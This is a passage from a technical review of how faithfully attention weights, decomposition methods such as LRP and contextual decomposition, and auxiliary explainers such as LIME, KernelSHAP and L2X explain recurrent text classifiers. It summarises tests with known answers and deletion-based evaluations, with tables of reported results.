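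According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues (2020) reject attention as explanation on more philosophical grounds. They argue that a causal explanation requires an intervention that changes one variable and leaves the others alone, which they consider impossible for attention in a deep network. The experiments above do change the weights while holding the hidden states fixed, but they can't establish that an effect of the hidden state at "worth" is an effect of the word "worth".

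### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether Jain and Wallace had chosen suitable datasets. They retrained each LSTM with uniform attention, which gives every state the same weight.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Stanford treebank | 0.831 | 0.822 |
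| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention makes almost no difference in the last three rows. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their other experiments, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept the treebank as a borderline case. One of the dropped datasets was 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations. Someone reading a heat map rarely knows whether the network needed its attention layer, so the result is also a reason to run this check first.

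Vashishth and colleagues argue more generally that in a network that reads a single text, attention is only a kind of gate, because each weight depends on that text alone. In tasks with two texts, or in translation, the weights also depend on a question, a second sentence or the translation so far, and altering them hurt performance far more. Using uniform weights in both training and testing lowered the score by 0.8 points on IMDB but by 41.8 points on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. In translation on the Multi30k dataset, it lowered the BLEU score from 31.3 to 20.9.

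The inference result shows that the network needs the information in the attention weights, but not that a large weight marks a word that decided the prediction. Their classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's states, so the second sentence can influence the prediction only through the weights. With uniform weights, the network has no information about the second sentence, and its accuracy falls from 75.7% to 33.9%, about chance for three classes. In the LSTM that Neely and colleagues used, the classifier receives averages from both sentences, and uniform weights lowered accuracy on SNLI only from 80.7% to 80.4%. The size of the drop therefore depends on how the designer connected the network.

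Hospital notes provide a better test, because they are long and mostly irrelevant to any one question. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) found that adding attention to LSTMs raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.71 for predicting readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for predicting death within a year. Even so, the weights correlated only modestly with gradients, with an average τ between 0.24 and 0.49 across tasks and classes, and in most cases alternative weights again left the prediction unchanged. Weak correlations therefore also occur on tasks where attention improves performance.

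Jain and colleagues then replaced the learned weights with ones from a logistic regression that ignores word order. For each position, they took the absolute value of the word's coefficient and passed these values through a softmax. In networks they had already trained, this replacement lowered the AUC only from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.83 to 0.80 for death, although the two sets of weights often differed considerably. Because the replacement weights emphasize words that predict the outcome, this suggests that the LSTM needed attention to focus on informative words, but that its predictions depended little on exactly how it distributed the weights among them.

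### Using the weights to guide a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention comes from using the weights in a different model. They replaced the LSTM with a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word separately, and averaged its outputs using a fixed set of weights for each text. If the weights identify useful words, the simpler model should perform well with them.

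| F1 of the guided model | Diabetes | Anemia | Stanford treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learns itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights were better than those the simpler model learned on its own. The adversary's weights were much worse on every dataset except Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception partly to the small number of predictive words in Anemia records, which makes it hard for an adversary to move far from the original weights.

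This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but it is limited as evidence of faithfulness for two reasons. First, the test measures whether the highlighted words predict the label, and a word can do that without having decided the LSTM's prediction. Second, the weights themselves may contain information. The simpler model processes each word without its context, but the LSTM computed the weights from the whole text, so they could encode information about its prediction, much as a trained selector's choice of words can encode the answer. On IMDB, the simpler model guided by these weights scored slightly higher than the LSTM, 0.905 against 0.902.

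The adversary's poor result is also hard to interpret. The IMDB adversary's weights gave the guided model, which used them to average separate words, an F1 of only 0.700, but the adversary itself, which applied them to its own hidden states, had an F1 of 0.905. The weights may have accurately shown which states the adversary used, even though those states no longer corresponded to the words at their positions.

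### Removing the states with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith applied a lower standard, asking only whether attention weights identify the important hidden states, regardless of which words those states represent. To remove a state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the states would shrink toward zero in a way that never occurred in training.

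They used one dataset of questions sorted by topic and three of reviews sorted by rating, each with five or ten classes. Their main network has two levels. It combines words into sentence vectors, passes these through a bidirectional GRU, and computes attention weights over the sentences.

They first compared the effect of removing the state with the largest weight to that of removing a random state. Removing the state with the largest weight nearly always had the larger effect, and the exceptions were mostly near ties. But it changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, although most of the texts had few sentences. The two effects were also often almost equal, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

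Serrano and Smith then ranked the states and removed them in order until the predicted class changed. If a ranking puts the states that decided the prediction first, the class should change after few removals. They compared four rankings: by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random.

The three states from before show how the rankings can differ. Removing the first state, which has the largest attention weight, changes the logit from −0.53 to −1.23, so the prediction becomes more strongly negative. Removing only the second state changes the logit to 0.27 and makes the prediction positive. The gradient ranking puts the second state first, so removing states in that order flips the prediction after one removal. Following the attention ranking takes two.

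In the actual networks, attention usually did better than the random ranking but often did much worse than the gradient ranking. For ten of the 16 networks with a recurrent or convolutional layer below the attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

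The comparison somewhat favors the gradient because, unlike attention weights, it can distinguish states that support the predicted class from states that oppose it. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could instead define importance as influence toward any class. But the weights' lack of signs can't explain everything, since in many networks that applied attention directly to hundreds of words, removing most of the states, including all those with large weights, didn't change the prediction.

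This happened far less in networks that let each word's vector draw only on its close neighbors, and less still in networks where each word's vector drew on no other words. In that last group, attention weights did about as well as gradients. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few words over many states, so the remaining states can still support the prediction after the obvious ones are removed. Jain and Wallace's results with an averaging network suggest the same cause.

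*LiDDA* (2025) describes LinkedIn's system for estimating which advertising contacts led a customer to act. The system applies attention directly to the sequence of contacts. Its designers left out the LSTM used in an earlier approach, partly because an LSTM's states contain information about previous steps, which makes the attention weights harder to interpret.

Researchers still use the removal test, though often in its easiest form. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) checks its attention weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences of a legal case. *CVTA* (2026), which introduces an attention network for irregular medical time series, reports that masking the three variables with the largest weights raised the squared error by 0.042, while masking those with the smallest had almost no effect. It concludes that the weights are faithful.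 But Serrano and Smith's networks also did fairly well when large weights were compared with others. A harder test would check whether another ranking finds more important variables.

### Attention against other attributions

Several researchers have compared attention with other methods by how well each picks out the words that people would choose. Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, trained an LSTM with attention on pairs of sentences in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified the correct answer. They selected every word whose attention weight exceeded a threshold and compared these words with the highlights. They did the same for LIME and for Anchors, which looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change. The table gives the F1 score for overlap with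 the highlights, in percent.

| Method | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Attention with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 |

The extra terms encourage the network to concentrate its attention on a few words, without using the annotators' highlights. They helped a lot on the second sentence and little on the first. Annotators had highlighted 18.5% of the words in the first sentence and 35.2% in the second, so selecting every word would give F1 scores of about 31 and 52. Plain attention scored lower than this on both sentences.

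These scores measure plausibility. But LIME scored much better on the same network, which suggests that the network did respond to many of the highlighted words and that the attention weights did not reflect this.

Attention may also be faithful even when it looks implausible. In Mohankumar and colleagues' ordinary LSTMs, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp reviews, although it made up only 11.0% of the text. The network's state at a period may summarize the sentence before it, so attending to the period can be useful for the prediction without showing the reader which words mattered.

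Lopardo and colleagues compare attention with LIME mathematically for a small transformer. They derive an approximate formula for LIME's scores that, unlike raw attention weights, takes the output layer into account. A word's LIME score is close to zero if replacing the word with the unknown-word token would barely change the weighted vector at its position. In effect, LIME measures what the word adds relative to that token, while the attention weight measures only how much of the position's vector enters the weighted average.

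Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers should stop using attention to identify the inputs that decided a prediction. They note that the goal in most papers in the dispute is to find which input words mattered most, usually to help a developer. Gradient methods, relevance propagation and occlusion were designed to find these words, and they follow the computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe one point along the way. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. They add that even in translation, where attention first became popular as an explanation, methods designed to find important words matched words with their translations better than attention did in a 2019 experiment by Ding and colleagues.

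Bastings and Filippova's argument is convincing for that purpose, but they endorse none of the alternatives and list the faults of these methods, including the unnatural inputs that occlusion creates. They also accept that attention may suit other purposes and users. Strout and colleagues (2019) found that people finished a task faster with attention maps from a network trained to imitate human highlights than with random maps or ordinary attention.

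Other studies with people provide limited evidence on the dispute. In Mohankumar and colleagues' study, participants preferred the attention maps of networks trained for low conicity to those of ordinary LSTMs in 72.3% of cases on Yelp and 62.2% on sentence pairs, but a preference shows only that an explanation is plausible. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), 180 participants judged when an image classifier would be right, and those who saw heat maps did no better than those who saw no explanation. But Akula and Zhu use "attention" to mean any heat map over an image, including those from LIME and relevance propagation, so the study didn't test attention weights in recurrent networks.

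### From reading weights to changing them

Most work on attention now concerns transformers, which have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that the 2019 results pushed researchers from looking at attention weights toward switching off individual heads and observing the effect on the model. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the dispute, treating a change in attention as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model's behavior has changed, so it also measures the output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original dispute was mainly about classifiers. It tests language models by shifting 16% to 24% of their attention and checking whether their behavior changes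 in the predicted direction.

Other researchers use the weights as raw material for a better explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes this as a largely unexplored possibility and cites earlier work that multiplies the weights by their gradients. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn from experiments how much to trust each head. They remove random parts of a language model's input, record how the probability of its answer changes, and fit one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score for a part $s_i$ of a new input is then

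$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that the head gives to that part, averaged over the words of the answer. In one example, a model had to find the shortest of three field goals in a football report. One head attended to the three distances, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. Simply averaging all the heads can be quite inaccurate, but the learned combination predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new input.

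This method treats attention weights as an explanation only after measuring their relation to the output, using an auxiliary model that takes the weights as inputs. The method doesn't carry over directly to the recurrent classifiers of the 2019 dispute, because they usually have only one set of attention weights, which leaves nothing to choose between.

Experiments that change attention directly also show that it can influence a prediction without fully explaining it. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studies models that go through extra internal steps before answering questions about images. Its experiments removed those steps and changed only how the model distributed its attention over the image when it answered. This restored some of the correct answers that the extra steps had made possible, but even ideal attention recovered only 49% to 60% of them.

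## Tests of whether decomposition and auxiliary models report what the network computed

In the experiments on attention weights, nobody knew which words the networks had really used, so researchers had no correct explanation to compare the weights with. Tests of decomposition and auxiliary models face the same problem. Several avoid it by using small tasks, hand-built networks or specially assembled texts, for which the researchers know at least part of the right explanation in advance.

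### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs to add two numbers and another 50 to subtract one number from another. Each LSTM had a single hidden unit and read a vector with two coordinates at every step. The numbers that mattered, $n_a$ and $n_b$, appeared in the first coordinate at two random positions. Every other step had a distracting number in the second coordinate:

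$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cdots & n_a & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_b & \cdots & 0 \\ n_1 & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_t & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_T \end{pmatrix}$$

The networks learned to ignore the distractors almost perfectly. Their average squared error was below 0.0001 on sequences of 13 or 14 steps, which were longer than any they had trained on. In a correct explanation, the score at the first number's position should therefore rise in step with $n_a$. The score at the second number's position should rise with $n_b$ in addition and fall with it in subtraction, and all other positions should score zero.

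The table gives the correlation between each number and its score, in percent, averaged over the 50 networks. The last column shows how much of the total score, ignoring signs, fell on the two numbers in the subtraction task.

| Method | Addition, $n_a$ | Addition, $n_b$ | Subtraction, $n_a$ | Subtraction, $n_b$ | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
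| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, half each | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |

Contextual decomposition is near perfect on addition but fails on subtraction, where the sign for the first number is wrong on average. Its results also vary widely between networks, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 points for the two correlations. The proportional rule for relevance propagation fails on both tasks. Its 15% share on the two numbers is about what evenly spread scores would give over 13 or 14 positions.

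The two tasks require different things of the gates, because a network can add numbers without tracking their order but has to remember which came first to subtract them. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the activations, particularly the gates, are saturated, meaning that they are on the flat part of their curve.

The expression $\tanh(3 + 3)$ shows the difficulty. Its value is almost exactly 1, and $\tanh(3)$ is 0.995, so whichever 3 is added first raises the value by 0.995 and the other adds only 0.005. Contextual decomposition averages over the two orders and gives each term 0.5. Yet removing either term changes the output by just 0.005, because the other keeps it near 1.

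Giving each input 0.5 is a reasonable way to share credit, but it causes trouble when the activation is a gate. Suppose a forget gate stays open because of both $n_a$ and a later distractor, and either would be enough. Contextual decomposition credits part of the gate's value to the distractor. When the gate multiplies what the cell has stored about $n_a$, that part becomes a mixed term and drops out of $n_a$'s score, although the gate would have stayed open without the distractor. The same thing can happen at every later step. This would explain the failure, but Arras and colleagues offer saturation only as a possible cause. They did not test it, which they could have done by training networks with less saturated gates.

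Signal-take-all relevance propagation avoids the problem because it treats the gate as a fixed number and assigns no relevance to an input for opening it. This works in the arithmetic test, where the output is a simple difference and the inputs don't interact. But in the reward experiment, the same rule gave no relevance to the money bag, which contributed only by opening a gate. Arras and colleagues therefore call their arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient.

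### LSTMs with weights set by hand

A trained network can reach the right answer in ways its designer doesn't expect. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) removed this uncertainty by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand. Hao tested occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and signal-take-all relevance propagation, but not contextual decomposition.

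One network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its single cell goes up by a fixed amount at each "a" and down by the same amount at each "b", so every letter matters equally. But in "aabbb", relevance propagation assigns all the relevance to the last "b". The cell is back at zero after four letters, and because the method divides relevance in proportion to values, that zero gets none, and neither do the four letters that produced it.

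Hao checked this explanation by opening the gates slightly less, so that the cell no longer returned exactly to zero. The test used 1,000 strings in which the counts were equal at some point. With gates at 0.982, relevance propagation blanked out the letters up to that point in only 0.2% of the strings, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1%. With gates almost exactly at 1, the method blanked out those letters in 99.8% of the strings, and accuracy was 100%. The case may be realistic, since Weiss and colleagues found in 2018 that LSTMs trained on similar languages learn to use their cells as counters.

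A second task is to decide whether a string contains "a" followed by "b", or one of three similar pairs, with any letters in between. Hao built two networks for it that classify every string identically. One uses counters, while the other simulates a finite automaton by clearing its cell at each step and writing in the new state and the latest letter.

The correct explanation for "acb" highlights the "a" and the "b". For the network with counters, relevance propagation highlighted only the "b", because the "a" acts by allowing a later "b" to count, as the money bag did for the coins. For the automaton network, relevance propagation and both simple gradient scores assigned all the relevance to the last letter, whatever came before it. This doesn't explain why "acb" counts as a match and "cb" does not, though it could be defended as a description of where the final state was written.

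Relevance propagation did better on a third task, predicting the next closing bracket. It highlighted the matching open bracket, while all the gradient methods gave zeros because the network was so saturated. Hao concludes that heat maps in general should be viewed with skepticism, because users don't know what kind of computation a trained network has learned and so can't tell whether their method suits it.

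Pairs of inputs also cause trouble in trained LSTMs. Bastings and colleagues ran experiments in which a planted token counted only when a second one was present. To find both tokens in a long movie review, a reader would have had to go an average of 212 words down the gradient-times-input ranking, compared with 161 words down a random ranking.

### Mixed documents and distant subjects

Tests on ordinary language need a weaker form of ground truth. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network classifies such a document as a post about hockey, the word that mattered most should come from a hockey post, so an explanation method scores a hit if its top-ranked word does.

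The other test uses networks that read the start of a sentence and predict whether the upcoming verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the verb's number depends on "link", not on the nearer noun "editor". When the network predicts correctly, a method scores a hit if it ranks the subject above every other word.

Poerner and colleagues adapted LIME for these tests. LIMSSE, their version, gives the network runs of one to six adjacent words instead of random selections, so the word order stays intact. Like LIME, it then fits a linear model to the outputs. The table shows the percentage of hits for a GRU and an LSTM on each task.

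| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Verbs, GRU | Verbs, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 92 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | 79 | 92 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 94 | 93 | 85 | 83 | 62 | 67 |
| Occlusion | 80 | 74 | 78 | 60 | 91 | 86 |
| Gradient times input | 88 | 81 | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |

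LIMSSE has a small lead on the hybrid documents and falls far behind on the verbs. Topics and sentiments usually show up in short phrases, which fit into its samples, but a verb and its subject can be far apart. A linear model fitted to fragments of at most six words can't detect that the network connected two words ten places apart, and in one long sentence LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns regardless of their role. Choosing the word before the verb would have found the subject 66% of the time, about as often as LIMSSE did.

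LIMSSE also did better when fitted to the network's numerical scores than when fitted only to the predicted class. On Yelp, using only the class lowered its hit rate from 94% to 81% for the GRU and from 93% to 83% for the LSTM.

Relevance propagation does well throughout, as does DeepLIFT, a related method that passes back the difference from a baseline input. Cell decomposition works well on the LSTM but less well on the GRU. Poerner and colleagues advise against it because it misses information that travels outside the additive path through the network's memory.

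The answer keys are imperfect. A negative review can contain a positive sentence. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue to a plural verb, but a method that ranks it first gets no credit. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute percentages unreliable but argue that the comparisons still hold. That seems fair for large differences, such as the one between LIMSSE and relevance propagation on verbs, but not for differences of two or three points.

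At least the answer key doesn't depend on what looks relevant to people. Poerner and colleagues give the example of the surname "Kolstad", which appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network could easily learn to treat the name as a sign of electronics. Relevance propagation marked it as relevant, but a human annotator did not.

### Words the network could do without

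Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (*Can I Trust the Explainer?*, 2019) object that Poerner and colleagues still had to assume that the network uses the subject to predict the verb. Camburu and colleagues instead test explainers on the rationale generator of Lei and colleagues, a network whose working is partly known because its predictor rates a beer using only the words that its selector picked.

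The unselected words could still matter if the choice of words carried a code. To rule this out, Camburu and colleagues ran the selector a second time, on nothing but the words it had picked. With $S(x)$ for the words selected from a review $x$, they kept the review only if

$$S(S(x)) = S(x)$$

If the selector picks the same words when given only those words, the predictor gets the same input with or without the rest of the review, so its prediction doesn't change. In one example, the selector and predictor use "very" as a code. The selector picks "very" from any review containing "very good", and the predictor returns the top rating. Given "very" alone, the selector picks nothing, so the check removes the review.

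They also needed words that the network clearly relied on, so they counted a selected word as clearly relevant if removing it changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They removed all reviews without such a word. This left about 44,600 reviews covering three aspects of beer, each with one or two clearly relevant words and more than 100 irrelevant ones on average. An explanation should never rank an irrelevant word above a clearly relevant one.

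The table shows the percentage of reviews in which an irrelevant word ranked first, and the percentage in which at least one irrelevant word ranked above a clearly relevant one.

| Method | First place: appearance | First place: aroma | First place: palate | Any error: appearance | Any error: aroma | Any error: palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 24.4 | 32.1 | 13.9 |
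| KernelSHAP | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.5 | 9.2 |
| L2X | 6.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 29.8 |

All three methods are far better than chance, since a random ranking would put an irrelevant word first about nine times in ten. KernelSHAP beats L2X in every column and LIME beats it in four of the six. (On a further measure, the average number of irrelevant words ranked too high, L2X beat LIME for appearance and aroma.)

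L2X's poor result is surprising because the test suits L2X's aim better than it suits LIME's. Camburu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model uses only "very good", the two words L2X is meant to find. The Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", because they also take into account what the model would return if some of the words were missing. Each answer is correct for what its method aims to measure, but the test counts only the first as correct.

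Camburu and colleagues blame the fact that L2X must be given the number of words to select in advance. They set this number to the average that human annotators had highlighted, which was 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate, but the network had selected only about 17, 11 and 9. A later thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adds that the network may also have selected most of the redundant words, in which case the test would put KernelSHAP and LIME at little disadvantage.

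In one review, the network based its palate rating on the single word "gorgeous". L2X left that word out of its top choices and ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highly. A person judging the explanation would probably have preferred L2X's words, since "gorgeous" doesn't describe how a beer feels in the mouth.

The test guarantees only that removing all the unselected words at once leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose a selector picks "disappointed" from a review because the review also contains "Iran", and would otherwise have picked "interesting". Given only "disappointed", it picks "disappointed" again, so the review passes the check. Yet "Iran" determined the outcome, and the test would count an explanation that ranked it first as wrong. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that words whose effects cancel out can escape the check, but says this should rarely cause wrong penalties.

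### Deleting the highest-ranked words

For most networks, no correct explanation is known, so researchers usually rely on a deletion test. They remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the prediction changes. Arras and colleagues ran this test on a bidirectional LSTM trained on the five-class Stanford treebank. They removed up to three words from each sentence, starting with the word that most favored the true class, and measured how much accuracy fell. In sentences that the LSTM had misclassified, they also removed the words that counted most against the true class to see whether accuracy rose.

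On their scale, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing words in the order that occlusion gives them.

| Method | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |
| Occlusion, measured by the logit | 96 | 50 |
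| Occlusion, measured by the probability | 100 | 100 |

Relevance propagation and contextual decomposition come close to occlusion in the first test, and the five-point gap is well within the reported spread of up to 16. The choice of rule for gates again greatly affects how well relevance propagation does. An earlier deletion test by Ancona and colleagues, which Poerner and colleagues describe, treated the gates differently, and this may explain why relevance propagation did worse there than occlusion and gradients.

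The methods rank differently on the sentiment LSTM than on subtraction. Contextual decomposition does well on sentiment after failing on subtraction, while gradient times input drops from almost perfect to mediocre. For subtraction, the correct explanation is known, but the task involves only one hidden unit and no language. The sentiment LSTM is a realistic network, but nobody knows the correct explanation of its predictions, and deletion is an imperfect substitute.

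### What deletion gets wrong

Deleting a word creates a text unlike those the network learned from. If the prediction changes, the deleted word may have been important, or the network may have reacted to a broken sentence. Du and colleagues found that removing irrelevant words sometimes caused a large drop in probability because the removal damaged the grammar.

Deletion tests also favor methods that work by deletion. Occlusion scores a word by how much the output changes when the word is removed, which is also what the test measures. The table above shows how much this match can affect the results. In the second column, occlusion scores 50 when it measures changes in the logit and 100 when it measures changes in the probability, which, like accuracy, takes the competing classes into account.

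The subtraction networks are an even clearer case. Occlusion put only a quarter of its scores on the two numbers that mattered. But if methods were tested on those networks by blanking out their highest-scoring input and recording the change in the output, occlusion would get the best possible result despite its explanation being known to be wrong, because it finds that input by trying them all.

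Removing words can leave a broken sentence, which makes deletion tests harder to interpret. Hao's task of finding pairs of letters avoids this problem, because removing a letter always leaves a valid string. Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no matching pair was left. The best possible method would remove 42.7% of the string on average, and random removal took 96.1%. For the network with counters, integrated gradients needed 47.5%, occlusion 61.8% and relevance propagation 64.3%. Occlusion fell behind integrated gradients partly because it gives both a's in "aacb" a score of zero, since removing either one leaves a match. For the automaton network, occlusion needed 52.6% and every other method about 95%, no better than chance. The ranking of methods therefore depends on how the network works, even when the shortened inputs are valid.

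### Decomposition against LIME

Du and colleagues deleted whole clauses to try to avoid broken grammar. They collected 142 texts from the treebank in which "but" joins two clauses, such as "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious". They deleted the clause with the higher score for the predicted class and measured the average drop in that class's probability.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Two-way GRU |
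|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Naive state changes | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |

REAT is ahead on all three networks, clearly on the LSTM and narrowly on the others. Du and colleagues attribute this partly to the rival methods scoring only single words, so that errors accumulate when the scores are added up for a clause. But REAT's score for a clause is also exactly the sum of its word scores, so REAT's advantage must come from the word scores.

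REAT's lead may come from favoring the second part of the sentence. It reduces the scores of early words to allow for forgetting, so it tends to favor the second part on a network that reads from left to right. The test offers only two parts to choose from, and the part after "but" usually expresses the overall judgment. Du and colleagues did not report how well a rule that always deletes the second part would do. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the two-way GRU has no such preference built in, and REAT's lead there is no smaller than on the ordinary GRU.

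The result is the opposite for single words. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) compared contextual decomposition with LIME and other methods on the same LSTMs. They deleted the top 20% of words in each text and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability.

| Method | Stanford treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
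| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.783 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.764 |
| Occlusion | 0.441 | 0.630 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.384 | 0.495 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.542 |

(HEDGE, their own top-down method, scores each word here by giving it to the network alone.)

Chen and colleagues take the low scores of contextual decomposition as confirmation of Jin and colleagues' criticism that its phrase scores depend too much on context, although KernelSHAP did worse on the treebank. LIME did much better than contextual decomposition on IMDB, but the test suits LIME. LIME fits its weights to copies of the text with many words missing, and deleting a fifth of a long review produces such a copy. Contextual decomposition describes what the network does with the complete text, and it may have done that well but still predict poorly what the network does with 40 words missing. Occlusion, which removes one word at a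 time, did better than HEDGE when only a few words were deleted, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because occlusion's criterion matches the test.

Another test scattered the words of the most important phrase in each tree through the sentence. If the phrase works as a unit, this should make the network less confident. For the LSTMs, confidence dropped by 0.020 on the treebank and 0.050 on IMDB with HEDGE's phrases, against 0.015 and 0.038 with phrases from agglomerative contextual decomposition. These effects are small for both methods, and the test doesn't separate the loss of the phrase from the damage to the rest of the sentence.

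REAT beat LIME in a test that removed clauses, while LIME beat contextual decomposition in a test that removed words. These results don't conflict, because the experiments used different decomposition methods and deletions, but they also don't show whether decomposition or auxiliary models are more faithful. Tests with known correct answers are better evidence. In Poerner and colleagues' results, relevance propagation did better than a LIME-style model when distant words mattered, and slightly worse when they didn't.

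### Other measures and other pairings

Deleting the highlighted words tests whether they were necessary for the prediction, and keeping only those words tests whether they are sufficient. *ERASER* (2019) uses both measures to compare attention, gradients and LIME. Five of its comparisons involve an LSTM that reads word vectors from BERT, a transformer. In all five, removing the words LIME highlighted lowered the prediction's probability most, by 0.187 to 0.437, compared with 0.036 to 0.129 for attention. Keeping only LIME's words also preserved the prediction better than keeping only attention's. However, attention agreed with human highlights better than LIME did in three of the five comparisons.

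The same comparison with an LSTM on ordinary word vectors was much less clear. On two datasets, removing the top words hardly changed the prediction for any method, with drops of at most 0.046, so no method could show much of an advantage there.

Different measures can also rank the same method very differently. *DeepFaith* (2025), which proposes an explanation method of the same name, applies ten faithfulness measures to an LSTM trained on IMDB. LIME beat integrated gradients on insertion (0.890 to 0.832), which adds words back in order of importance and gives a higher score the faster the prediction recovers. But LIME did much worse on deletion (0.551 to 0.167), where lower is better. LIME's average rank across all ten measures was 7.7 on this LSTM and 4.6 on one trained on news articles.

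No study yet seems to have directly tested all three families on one recurrent network. *ERASER* has no decomposition method. Poerner and colleagues left out attention because it needs a special architecture, and Arras and colleagues left out LIME and L2X because these draw samples or learn from further data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) modifies datasets so that the features a model must use are known. It finds several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and rationales, but does not test decomposition. Comparing the three families therefore requires combining results from different networks, datasets and measures, which is risky because each of these can greatly change the ranking of the methods.

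### Newer tests on time series

Recent work on answer keys has turned to time series, where researchers can plant a pattern at a known time. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package for generating such data. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) examines deletion-style tests by scoring the same explanations with those tests and against planted patterns. A planted pattern is an imperfect answer key because it shows where the useful information is, but a network may use only part of that information.

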